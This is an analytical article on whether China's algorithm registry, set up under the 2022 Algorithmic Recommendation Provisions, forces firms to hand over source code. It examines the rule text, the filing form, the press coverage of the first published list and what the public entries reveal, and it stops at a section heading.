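# Does China's algorithm registry force firms to hand over source code?

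## The claim, the registry and the rule behind it

China's algorithm registry is a government website where internet companies file information about the algorithms that run their services, such as those that pick the next video, rank search results or assign a courier to an order. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened it on 1 March 2022. Its legal basis is the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions), which took effect the same day.

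That August the CAC published a first list of registered algorithms. The BBC's headline was "Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government", as quoted in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, a Pekingnology newsletter piece on the coverage. Some people went further and thought the filing rules gave the government direct access to the algorithms or the code underneath, according to Sheehan and Du (2022) in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan and Du worked through the registry's user manual and concluded that this "does not appear to be the case".

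The text of the rule supports the same conclusion. The known filing requirements do not oblige a firm to submit source code, the human-readable program text that engineers use to build software. Regulators do receive more than the public can look up, including an unpublished self-assessment report, and they have inspection powers that do not depend on the registry.

### What "handing over the algorithm" could mean

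The confusion comes partly from the word "algorithm", which means a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. A company can share its procedure in very different forms. When someone opens an app that recommends short videos, for example, the system typically gathers a few hundred candidate clips, estimates how likely the viewer is to finish or share each one, turns those estimates into a score, and shows the highest-scoring clips.

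The company can describe all this in words. The CAC's first public list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has a one-line description for the video and news apps of the Chinese site Phoenix: the algorithm uses people's past behaviour to recommend content that may interest them. That is probably accurate, but it wouldn't help anyone copy the algorithm. Weibo, a Chinese social network, filed a description that looks more exact, a formula for its "hot search" list that adds up search, discussion and dissemination popularity and multiplies the sum by an interaction-rate coefficient. Sheehan and Du point out that an outsider could more or less have guessed this formula.

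Source code is the program itself, which for the video app means the exact instructions for collecting candidates, computing scores and ordering the results. A regulator's engineers could read it to check, for example, whether a rule pushes down clips that mention a competitor. But the code of a modern recommender contains little of what the system has learned about taste. That information is in the model weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which engineers usually store in separate files. Without the weights, the code can compute scores but has no learned basis for them. The training data are the logs of who watched what, for how long, and what they skipped. Someone with the code and these logs could train a new model much like the original, but having only the names of the datasets would not be enough.

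A headline about firms handing over algorithms could refer to any of these. Handing over a paragraph of description does a firm little harm, but code and weights together would let the recipient run or copy the system. According to the BBC text that Pekingnology quotes, Meta and Alphabet have successfully argued in the United States that their algorithms are trade secrets, which gives some idea of how much companies value the algorithms themselves.

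The registry's name contains 算法备案, "algorithm filing", which English readers can easily take to mean filing the algorithm itself. Filing, or *beian* (备案), means putting required information on record with an authority, and the word also covers the resulting record. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Chinese authorities keep such records on construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. Most of these systems collect only a name, an organisation and a few other details, and they are explicitly not licensing systems.

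### The regulator and the making of the rule

The CAC, founded in 2014, is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy and also has a government identity. It has always dealt mainly with online content, though it later took on cybersecurity and data policy. Sheehan traces the 2022 Provisions to a dispute over content. In 2016 the founder of ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, told a magazine that its news app Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief because the algorithm matched readers with what interested them. Party newspapers attacked the idea for months. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Until then the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but now an algorithm made that choice. A register that ties each algorithm to a named company partly restores that accountability, and it can do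 so without any code.

The idea of a registry may have come from several sources. The legal academic Liu Deliang proposed one in 2016, after a student died after receiving bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Liu argued that without a register, neither the public nor regulators could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. By 2019 Liu wanted companies to disclose their algorithms publicly, but the eventual rule stops well short of that. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use, which gives basic descriptions of their purpose, functioning and types of data. The CAC also had its own model, a filing system for blockchain services that it had set up in 2019.

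The CAC released a draft of the new rules on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Nine party and government bodies, including the CAC, also signed a broader policy document dated 17 September, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021). (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.) The guidance came after the draft rules, but it added the support of eight other bodies. Its three-year plan for governing algorithms includes establishing a filing system, deciding which algorithms it covers and publishing the status of filings. The guidance also calls twice for protecting intellectual property in algorithms. That fits poorly with a plan to collect every firm's code but hardly rules one out, since a state can promise to protect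 secrets it has collected.

The final version is dated 31 December 2021, and the CAC announced it on 4 January 2022, according to Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022). The CAC had released the draft alone but issued the final rules jointly with the industry and information technology ministry, the police ministry and the national market regulator. The filing system went online the day the rules took effect. Companies could use it to enter their information and check its status, and ordinary users could look up filings, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022).

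On 9 November 2026 the CAC replaced that original system with a combined one for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media) and blockchain, at the same web address. The announcement, Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), concerns the platform and contains no new list of materials for firms to submit.

### Article 24, item by item

Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions sets out the filing duty. The table shows the Chinese original beside slightly reworded English from DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), and the two agree on every item. The Provisions list the algorithm types but do not define the other items, so the right-hand column gives their ordinary meaning.

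| What the provider reports | Chinese text | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Its name | 服务提供者的名称 | The company responsible |
| The form of the service | 服务形式 | How the service reaches users, such as an app or a website |
| The field of application | 应用领域 | What people use it for, such as news or shopping |
| The algorithm type | 算法类型 | A category from the list in Article 2 |
| A self-assessment report | 算法自评估报告 | The firm's own written account of its algorithm |
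| The content it intends to make public | 拟公示内容 | A draft of the public entry |

Article 2 names five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, push personalised content, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch and make decisions. The video recommender belongs under personalised pushing, and a food-delivery system under dispatch. The CAC can learn roughly what an algorithm does from its type, but not how it works or how well.

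Article 24 does not fix the contents of the self-assessment report, so a firm could in principle include a great deal of technical detail, but it is still a report the firm writes about itself. The last item requires a provider to mark out the content it intends to publish, so the drafters evidently expected from the beginning that the CAC would hold information the public would not see.

The strongest support for the claim in Article 24 is the phrase that follows the list, 等信息, which DigiChina translates as "and other such information". This leaves the list open, so the CAC can ask for more through its online form, and it has done so, for instance by requiring the names of training datasets. "Other such" most naturally means more of the same kind, and source code is very different from a company name or an algorithm type. But the fact that Article 24 doesn't mention source code doesn't prove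 that the form never asks for it, so the form has to be checked too.

The timing is also evidence against a handover. A provider has ten working days to file after the service starts, so the algorithm is already running when the filing arrives. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a piece for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise infers from this deadline that the drafters intended a simple registration, not a licence. The provider has another ten working days to update the filing if the information changes, and twenty to cancel it if the service closes.

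Under Article 25, the national or provincial internet regulator then checks whether the materials are complete. If they are, it must accept the filing within thirty working days, issue a number and publish the entry. If not, it must refuse the filing and give the reason. The article doesn't include a review of how the algorithm works, which suggests that the filing doesn't include the source code. The provider must display its number on its site or app with a link to the public entry. A firm that fails to file risks a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses or the case is serious, it risks a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

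Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal nature of such a filing. Liu Tianlong (2025), a master's student in law, describes four views in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*: the filing is in effect a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a mere administrative fact with no direct legal effect. Liu prefers the last, but also complains that the required contents are superficial and wants more detailed requirements for riskier algorithms. That complaint, from a critic inside China, is hard to reconcile with the idea that the filings contain the whole system.

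The August 2021 draft, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), doesn't mention code anywhere, and neither does the final rule. The draft is a useful check because Chinese regulators sometimes soften a severe text, as they did with the generative AI rules of 2023, so an early demand for code could have been dropped. The filing duty is in Article 20 of the draft, and the Chinese text of its first paragraph, which lists every item to be filed, is identical to that in the final Article 24. The CAC did change some administrative details. Firms got ten working days to report changes instead of five. The draft required them to cancel a filing thirty working days before closing a service (the English translation obscures this by saying "within"), while the final rule gives them twenty working days afterwards. The maximum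 fine rose from 30,000 yuan to 100,000. Article 8 of both texts mentions models and data, but it requires the provider to review them itself.

### Who has to file

The duty covers only providers of recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The 2022 Provisions do not define either term, so practitioners borrow the definition from an earlier CAC regulation on security assessments, which DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018) translates. That definition covers a list of services such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-apps (small programs that run inside a larger app), plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could incite people to a specific activity.

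The test covers many services. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, a practical guide to filing, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, lawyers at the Chinese firm Guantao, advise clients to read it broadly because any service that provides information to the public may fall under it. The early filings support this reading. Sheehan found that they included search filters and apps that recommend parenting tips, and the food-delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me registered too. By Wang and Yang's count, the CAC had published 448 filings for ordinary information-service algorithms by August 2024 and another 1,919 for deep synthesis, which a separate regulation brought under the filing duty in January 2023.

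The 2022 Provisions are narrower than their reputation in one respect, because the duty to file falls on whoever provides the service to users. Liu explains that the rule targets the recommendation service and not the technology, so a company that only designs or develops an algorithm for someone else does not have to file it. In practice the provider and the developer are often the same firm. Still, a government that wanted to collect source code would have had good reason to put the duty on the people who write it.

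Many companies were unsure at first whether the rule covered them and what they had to submit. In April 2022 the CAC started a campaign that ran until December. DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) contains the CAC's instructions to local offices, which included explaining the scope and requirements of filing to companies and pressing them to file promptly. By August the CAC had thirty filings ready to publish.

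## August 2022: the first public list and the reports of handed-over algorithms

The CAC published the thirty filings on Friday 12 August 2022, in a table with one row for each algorithm. Each row gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the products that use it, a sentence or so on its purpose and a filing number. None of the rows contains code. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, a law firm's note from the following week, counts 24 companies with filed algorithms, which ran in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-apps. Seventeen of the thirty algorithms push personalised content.

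Feng reported in the South China Morning Post article *China’s internet watchdog receives app algorithm information from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance* that Alibaba had six entries, Baidu three, Tencent two and ByteDance one. ByteDance's single entry covers three apps, including Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Some large companies were missing, including the ride-hailing firm Didi and the shopping sites JD.com and Pinduoduo, but the CAC said it would keep adding to the list.

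Reporters could see only what the table made public, not what else the companies had submitted. The coverage differs mainly in how each outlet handled the missing information.

### Headlines and the stories under them

Reuters reported that day that the companies had "submitted details of algorithms used in some of their products". The Star ran the story as *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022). The report was correct, but "details" is too vague to show what the companies had submitted.

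On 16 August, the BBC ran a story by Annabelle Liang (2022) under a headline about handing over "algorithm data", which could mean information about the algorithms, the data they process or the algorithms themselves. Liang is more careful in the story itself. In SLPI's full copy, *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, she writes that the companies "shared details", describes the public list and quotes an expert who doubted that the algorithms had gone to the government. Adom Online, a Ghanaian site, republished the story as *TikTok owner hands algorithm data to chinese government*, although TikTok was not on the list.

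Other editors dropped the word "details" from the headline but kept it in the story. Dasoo (2022), in *Chinese tech giants from Alibaba to Bytedance share algorithms with Beijing*, wrote only that the firms had "shared their algorithm details". Computing did the same in *Chinese tech giants share algorithms with the Government*, and its story also included the word "allegedly".

Bloomberg's report, which Time also carried, noted that the public list did not reveal the actual code and that it was unclear how much of their software the companies had shown regulators in private. Caixin Global's copy of the report, *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), had a subheading saying that the CAC required only basic information for now. In Fortune, McGregor's *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms* (2022) also left open whether firms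 had handed over "more granular, code-level details". CNBC's reporter, in a story on NBC Chicago's site, called the public filing thin and could not tell how much the regulator knew about the algorithms' inner workings. A story that Modern Ghana carried describes algorithms as closely guarded "secrets" and includes the same caveat near the end.

The newsletter The Peak went further, reporting in *China taps into tech algorithms* that the companies had "shared the inner workings of their algorithms" and that Western governments had tried and failed to get the same information. But the non-public items it goes on to name are the algorithms' security, the data they collect and the sources of their training data, which do not include the program itself.

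Most of the reporters who considered whether companies had handed over code said they didn't know. That was honest, but readers told it is "unclear" whether ByteDance gave Beijing its software will probably remember the suspicion better than the uncertainty. Reporters could also have learned more from the registry's user manual, which had been public since February. Pekingnology went through it the same week as the August reports, under the subtitle "Not as sexy as the headlines sound".

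### Schaefer and Zhai

Much of the coverage quotes at least one of two experts who seem to disagree. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, told the BBC that the data looked "surface level" and that "it doesn't look like the algorithms themselves have been submitted". Zhai Wei, executive director of a competition law research centre in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the companies had given the CAC "much more detailed" information than it published, including business secrets. SLPI's copy of the BBC story puts a "However" between their comments, but they spoke to different reporters, and Zhai was not answering Schaefer.

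Both can be right, because a company can give a regulator confidential documents and still keep its code. Bloomberg's report lists what the firms had to submit privately: an appraisal of the algorithm's security, the data it collects, whether that includes biometric or identity information, and the sources of the training data. Zhai could fairly call this a business secret, because a competitor would want to know which data Taobao uses to train its shopping recommendations, though the competitor would learn very little from it about how Taobao's engineers wrote the program.

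Zhai also made a weaker statement that fewer outlets repeated. In the version Time carried, he said the CAC required only basic information for the time being but might ask for more when investigating alleged data violations. Schaefer similarly distinguished the filing from what might come later, telling McGregor that the CAC's eventual access to the code was "a big question mark". Nothing in these stories indicates that either had seen a complete filing, so their remarks are informed guesses about its contents.

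Schaefer's wording may have added to the confusion. She told the BBC that she knew of no other country where people could see "a list of all of the pieces of code" that shape their decisions, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that the list included the code. She evidently meant a list that names the systems, since she had just said the algorithms didn't seem to have been submitted.

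Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought the regulators were "probably at the information collection stage", according to the story in Modern Ghana. She saw no sign that they had explicitly told companies to change their algorithms. At the end of August, the Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) took a similar view, that the public entries were not very different from what Facebook and YouTube already told their users, but that the CAC held more detailed data and had wide discretion to intervene. This discretion seems more concerning than the published descriptions.

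### From Douyin's filing to TikTok's algorithm

Kevin Xu drew a much stronger conclusion in his newsletter Interconnected. He called the announcement "monumental" because, as far as he knew, no major regulator had previously "gained access to the algorithms" behind the products it oversees. Now that the CAC had information on Douyin's recommendation algorithm, he added, "it also effectively has TikTok's algorithm as well".

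The argument has three premises: ByteDance filed Douyin's algorithm, the filing gave the CAC that algorithm, and TikTok uses the same one. The first premise is true, since Douyin is on the list.

The third is partly true. Xu describes ByteDance's algorithms as a common layer shared across its apps. Cain (2022), in *Social Media’s Impact on Homeland Security*, reports that researchers at Citizen Lab, an internet research institute at the University of Toronto, found that Douyin and TikTok had the same base code with changes for different markets. But even identical programs would have different model weights if one were trained on data from American users and the other on data from Chinese users. Pekingnology likewise assumed that the two platforms "vary a lot by now" but might share the same basic logic.

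Several reports pointed out that the rule doesn't apply to TikTok. Article 2 of the 2022 Provisions limits them to services within mainland China, and TikTok operates only elsewhere, so it has nothing to file, as National Technology News' *Chinese companies ‘share algorithm details’ with CCP for first time* explained. Xu acknowledges this, but it doesn't rebut his argument, which relies on Douyin, a service the rule plainly covers.

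The second premise fails. In a single sentence, Xu goes from saying the CAC has "information on" an algorithm to saying it has the algorithm itself. The only document he cites as support is the public list, whose entry for Douyin briefly describes the behaviour the system tracks and the content it recommends. A regulator with a fuller description of Douyin's recommender would also have a rough description of TikTok's, which might be useful but would not let anyone run or copy the app.

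A reader translated Xu's post into Chinese, and Xu revised the translation. The Chinese version repeats the claim about access near the beginning, but its passage on TikTok is softer, saying that the CAC has "in theory" learned how TikTok's algorithm works by reviewing Douyin's. By the end, it says the regulator has obtained the algorithms' "logic and information", which is much closer to what a filing could contain.

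Xu's reasoning would be more persuasive if the CAC obtained Douyin's code in some other way. The CAC would then learn a good deal about TikTok from the shared base code, though it would still lack the weights.

### Who said "source code"?

Xu doesn't use the words "source code", and nobody quoted in the Bloomberg, BBC, Fortune or CNBC stories says the registry requires it. When Sheehan and Du rejected the idea that December, they attributed it only to "some". The claim seems to have spread mostly by implication, through headlines that left out the word "details" and through comparisons with other disputes. Computing, for example, notes that in 2020 ByteDance refused to hand over TikTok's source code when the Trump administration was pressing it to sell the app's American business. A reader could easily infer that ByteDance had now given the source code to Beijing.

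American critics of TikTok had good reason to use a more direct version of the claim. On 14 September 2022, a month after the list came out, the journalist Geoffrey Cain gave written testimony to the Senate's homeland security committee. He said that ByteDance answers to the Communist Party and that its engineers in China developed TikTok's algorithm. He cited the Chinese government's 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, the board seat that came with it, and China's security and intelligence laws. He did not mention the algorithm registry.

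Later critics made similar arguments. In *TikTok Generation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Frederick (2023) wrote of the party's "likely control over TikTok's algorithm". She cited ByteDance's role in designing it and a statement by the FBI's director that the Chinese government could control the recommendations. Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* relies on the board seat. In March 2024, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, argued that the party has access to ByteDance's technology through the party cells inside the company (FDD (2024)). These arguments concern ownership and party organisation and don't depend on the registry. The critics may have overlooked the registry, so their use of other evidence doesn't prove that it takes no code.

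The conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters picked up the August list and exaggerated it in a different way. Bloomberg had reported that companies must tell the CAC whether the data they collect include sensitive biometric or identity information, which a company can answer with a yes or no, without handing over the data itself. In its opening sentence, NewsBusters turned this into a party demand for "more user data information", including "non-public" data.

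### The bank rules of 2014–15

Another Chinese regulator had already tried to collect source code, so it was plausible that one would do so again. In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC) issued guidance on "secure and controllable" technology in banks, followed on 26 December by detailed procurement guidelines. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRC banking regulators impose tougher IT security rules on Chinese banks* (2015) lists filing source code among the specific requirements. A second legal commentary, Mondaq's *Securing China's Banking IT*, says the demand was in an annex, under which the source code of certain hardware and software would go to the CBRC's IT department "for the record".

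The New York Times brought the rules to a wider audience in January 2015, when Mozur (2015) reported in *New Rules in China Upset Western Tech Companies* that suppliers to Chinese banks would have to "turn over secret source code", accept invasive audits and build back doors into their products. Mondaq's *China banking IT regulation tightened up* said the rules also called for at least 75 percent of a bank's technology to be "secure and controllable" by 2019, and predicted that foreign vendors would face pressure to localise.

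American and European trade groups objected, and some technology executives privately thought China might back down over the code, according to Out-Law News, citing the Wall Street Journal. In April 2015, less than four months after issuing the guidelines, the CBRC suspended them. In its notice, it cited suggestions from banks and "related parties", according to Martina and Shih (2015), in *China suspends bank-technology rules that sparked backlash*. The regulator planned to amend and reissue the rules, according to Gulf Times' *China suspends new bank tech rules after backlash*. It later called in Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and other Western firms to hear and comment on its proposal to revive them, according to Finextra's *China revives controversial bank procurement rules*.

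The bank rules called for source code as part of a filing, so the algorithm registry can't be defended on the ground that a filing is only paperwork and can't include code. Unlike Article 24 of the 2022 Provisions, however, the bank rules named source code explicitly. A regulator might have preferred to leave the term out of a public rule after it had already caused an international dispute. The bank guidelines were not public when lawyers began writing about them, and Mozur relied on a copy that foreign technology companies had obtained.

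A secret demand for code would be harder to hide in the algorithm registry. The registry has thousands of filings, so engineers and lawyers at many companies would have had to know about the demand. But most of them work for Chinese firms, which have more to lose than Cisco or IBM by complaining to a foreign newspaper.

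## What firms file and what is published

The registry's user manual tells companies to file through the online system, which Pekingnology took to mean that there is no other way to file. If so, a company that gave the CAC its code as part of a filing would have had to submit it through the online form.

The manual includes screenshots of most of that form. From these, Sheehan and Du concluded that the registry demands "both more and less than previously understood". Companies also submit a security report and information about their training data, which the public entries leave out, but the registry doesn't seem to give the government access to the code. Sheehan and Du say further reporting supports this last conclusion.

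### The form in order

The table follows Pekingnology's reading of the manual. The limits are in Chinese characters, so 200 characters is about one short paragraph.

| Part of the form | What the firm enters | Format and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, type, location, address, web link, monthly active users, business licence | Basic records |
| Product | Name, service offered, how users reach it, whether it is active, type of user, real-name registration, earlier government approvals | Basic records |
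| Product functions | Each function's name, description and place in the product | Description under 500 characters |
| Basic algorithm information | Type, name, launch date, version number, field of application, self-assessment report, text for publication | Two uploads of up to 20 MB each |
| Detailed attributes | Short description, usage scenario, kind of input data, use of biometric or identity information | Description up to 200 characters, the rest from menus or yes/no |
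| Training data | Names and short descriptions of open-source and self-built datasets | Text fields |
| Algorithm strategy | Not shown in the manual | Unknown |
| Risks and safeguards | Not shown in the manual | Unknown |

Much of this information concerns the company and its product. An official could use it to open the right app and see the feature as a user does. The version number identifies the release the company has filed but doesn't give the CAC a copy of it.

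The typed fields are too short for a program of any size, so only the uploads could contain one. The 20 MB limit leaves room for around half a million lines of code, at about 40 characters a line. But the CAC labels the two uploads as a self-assessment report and a text for publication, and Sheehan and Du note that the report has to be a PDF, which is an awkward format for software. The model weights behind a large video or shopping app wouldn't fit, because 20 MB holds only about five million numbers at the common size of four bytes each, and those models are far bigger.

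### Do firms have to name their datasets?

Sheehan and Du, writing for Carnegie, say a company must list every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the model, with the source of each. Pekingnology, working from the same manual, says a company can leave the entire dataset section blank.

Pekingnology is probably right about the form, since it makes a specific point about what a company can skip, while Sheehan and Du mainly explain what the fields are for. But in practice, officials could have returned filings with blank sections as incomplete, and companies might then have treated the optional fields as compulsory.

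The form for generative AI seems to have dropped the dataset names. Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023), published a year after the first list, describes the form's fields. (AIGC is short for AI-generated content.) The company states whether its training data include overseas data or personal information, and selects from a menu how it generated the data. Companies still submit details of their data sources, according to Pi, Li and Singh's comparison of the Chinese and British registers, *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). None of these accounts mentions uploading the data.

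The CAC could still learn something useful from a full list of dataset names, for example that a company trained its model on a foreign dataset or on its own users' chat logs.

### The two missing pages

The strategy and risk pages were the main gap in the 2022 evidence. "Algorithm strategy" could mean anything from a one-line summary to the full ranking rules. Pekingnology tried to interpret the term using Article 12 of the 2022 Provisions, which encourages companies to use tactics such as reducing the weight of some content and spreading out similar items so that they don't fill a feed. On that reading, a company would explain on the strategy page how it adjusts the model's raw results.

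Zhong Lun's list fills the gap for generative AI. The strategy page has three yes/no questions: whether the company processes its training data beforehand, what users type in, and the results afterwards. On the risk page, the company states whether it adds visible and hidden labels to AI-made content and whether it can remind users to label such content. It then chooses from menus how it protects user data, refutes false information and finds harmful material, and has 200 words at the end to explain its safeguards. The form's other technical questions cover the type of generative algorithm, the hardware it needs, its performance and its method of calculation, and no field on the form is for code.

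The pages for recommendation algorithms may well be different, and the CAC could have changed them between February 2022 and July 2023. But it would be strange for the CAC to ask a chatbot company three yes/no questions about strategy and ask a video app company for its source code on the equivalent page.

### The self-assessment report

This leaves the uploaded documents. Guangzhou's official filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four main ones:

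- a signed letter of commitment
- a statement of how the company carries out its responsibility for algorithm security
- the self-assessment report
- the text for publication

The company files its own details first and can begin the algorithm filing only after officials approve them. Pi and colleagues also list supporting documents, including the legal representative's identification and proof that the person responsible for the algorithm works at the company.

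The security statement mostly covers how the company organises itself. According to Zhong Lun, it names the department in charge of algorithm security and sets out internal policies on monitoring, penalties for violations, emergencies and ethical review. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, identify this statement and the self-assessment report as the weightier documents in a filing. They say the contents are fairly substantive and cover the company's structure, internal rules and security measures.

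The self-assessment report contains the most technical detail. Zhong Lun says it describes the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies, explains how the service uses the algorithm, sets out the risks and the controls on them, and gives a conclusion about security. Generative AI providers must also explain how they govern and label content, deal with rumours and protect users' rights.

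Pi and colleagues compared the CAC's seven templates for the report. Five are for recommendation, search, content filtering, ranking and dispatch. The other two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve the public and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. All seven require companies to cover risk mitigation and users' rights. The recommendation, search and ranking templates also require them to cover safeguards for content diversity, so a video app has to explain how it avoids showing people more and more of the same thing. The dispatch template instead requires companies such as food-delivery platforms to evaluate their dispatch system's decisions and cover model security. Both generative AI templates require sections on model security and data security.

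Source code isn't among the materials listed in the Guangzhou guide, Zhong Lun's list or Xie and Zhao's description. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a more recent overview by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, lists eight things that AI developers disclose through the algorithm filing and the separate large-model filing, and code isn't one of them. Pi and colleagues worked from the user manual and all seven templates, yet they mention source code only in a footnote about the British register, to make clear that that register doesn't hold any. The lawyers write for companies that are preparing to file, and those companies would probably want to know about a demand for code before anything else.

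Some items on the lists are still revealing. Yin and colleagues include "technical documentation", and Pi and colleagues include algorithm logic and model architecture, which is the arrangement of a model's parts, such as how many layers it has and how they connect. A competitor who had Douyin's architecture and a clear account of its logic would avoid much trial and error, though it would still have to write the program and find comparable data to train it on. A company could also include a few lines of code in its report to illustrate a point, and outsiders wouldn't know, because the CAC does not publish the reports.

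Liu complains that the filing requirements are too uniform. The templates differ by type of algorithm but not by how dangerous the algorithm is, so this only partly addresses the complaint. Liu also objects that companies get no warning about possible conflicts with trade secrets.

Sheehan and Du compare the filing to a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and performance. Model cards are usually public and often show whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. Chinese companies write one version of the filing for the government and another for the public, and the filing focuses on security as the government defines it.

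### How closely officials check

Xie and Zhao say that a filing usually takes two to three months, rather than the official thirty working days, because companies often have to correct their materials. Zhong Lun also reports more than two months, with several rounds of revision. But the lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described the ordinary algorithm filing as relatively easy and "largely a formality", and Pi and colleagues classify the review as a procedural check. Filings most likely take this long because officials return those with missing or vague answers, which doesn't require anyone to examine the software.

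The CAC may also lack the staff to do much more. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify what companies tell them. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to CAC officials. Such a regulator would probably find a written explanation more useful than the code. It could hire outside engineers, but they would have a lot to read. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the registry by November 2025.

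### What the public can read

The public information comes in two forms. The shorter one is a row in one of the lists that the CAC publishes in batches. According to ByteDance's row in the August 2022 list, the algorithm recommends posts, videos, goods and services based on users' past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. The longer one is a page with headings such as the algorithm's basic principle, operating mechanism, usage scenario and purpose.

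Pekingnology translated the longer text for Douyin. In it, ByteDance also says that it uses users' device and location information, and that a deep-learning model estimates how likely a user is to interact with each item. ByteDance then sorts the results, spreads out similar items and applies "intervention" before showing them. To keep people from seeing only what they already like, it includes some content from categories they seldom watch, plus a random item. ByteDance doesn't say how large the unfamiliar share is, how much a like counts compared with a finished video, or what "intervention" involves.

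Youku, Alibaba's video platform, shows how much the two forms can differ. According to the August list, its recommendation algorithm uses "basic information" and viewing history to suggest programmes. In *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, a notice to users with the same filing number, the company specifies that this information includes sex, age and region. It also discloses that it uses viewers' predicted preferences to show them commercial messages, including in other companies' apps, which the list doesn't mention.

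Youku describes its search algorithm in more technical detail. It finds candidate videos with an inverted index (a table of which videos contain which words) and a neural network that matches the meaning of a query to the videos. A relevance model then helps keep the results on topic. An engineer would recognise these standard methods but couldn't reproduce Youku's results from the description.

Alibaba's notice for its cloud-storage service, *阿里云盘算法服务说明*, is a complete example of the longer form and fits on one page. The algorithm scans the text, images, audio and video that users upload, store or share for pornography, gambling, violence, fraud, "feudal superstition" and other banned material. Several kinds of model assign each item a risk level, which determines how the company handles it. The notice therefore reveals that Alibaba scans even files that users only store, but it omits the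 confidence threshold for taking action and what happens to a file at each risk level. Someone with the code and the thresholds could work out how to get a banned file past the scanner, so both Alibaba and the CAC have a reason to keep them private.

Liu says that companies largely decide for themselves what to disclose in the public text, and that the result often contains little usable information. Zhong Lun advises clients to follow industry practice and avoid revealing trade secrets or technical know-how. Wang and Yang likewise say that a company can publish without giving away its secrets. The public text is therefore a poor guide to how much the CAC knows. For Douyin, the CAC also has the number of monthly users, the version filed, the answers about biometric and identity data, and the self-assessment report.

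### One formula, different rankings

For example, Weibo's public entry gives its hot-search formula: search, discussion and dissemination popularity are added together, and the sum is multiplied by an interaction-rate coefficient. Weibo doesn't define how it measures any of these four quantities.

Suppose two topics, a film star's wedding and a factory fire, are competing for the top place. The figures below are invented, with counts in thousands.

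| | Wedding | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 900 | 400 |
| Posts | 100 | 300 |
| Reposts | 200 | 300 |
| Interaction coefficient | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Score with one point for each search, post and repost | (900 + 100 + 200) × 0.6 = 720 | (400 + 300 + 300) × 0.5 = 500 |
| Score with one point per search, five per post and two per repost | (900 + 500 + 400) × 0.6 = 1,080 | (400 + 1,500 + 600) × 0.5 = 1,250 |

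If Weibo gives the same points for a search as for writing or sharing a post, the wedding ranks first. But it may give more points for writing or sharing, perhaps because that takes more effort than a search, and then the fire ranks first. Both weightings fit the published formula.

Weibo could also keep the equal points and change the coefficient. If it stopped counting interactions from suspected fake accounts and the wedding's coefficient fell to 0.4, the wedding's score would drop to 480, putting the fire ahead again. The formula also doesn't specify the period the counts cover, so a topic that was popular yesterday could rank above or below one that took off in the last ten minutes.

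Weibo could even remove the fire from the list by hand before calculating any scores, and the formula would still accurately describe how it ranks the remaining topics. Some companies acknowledge this kind of control in general terms. In its entry in the August list, Tencent says it uses "intervention strategies" to rank the top stories in its news app, but doesn't say what they are. The CAC should know more, because companies have to cover intervention strategies in the self-assessment report. But companies write that report themselves, and to check it officials would need to see the system's code, records or behaviour.

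## Beyond the form: inspection powers and model testing since 2023

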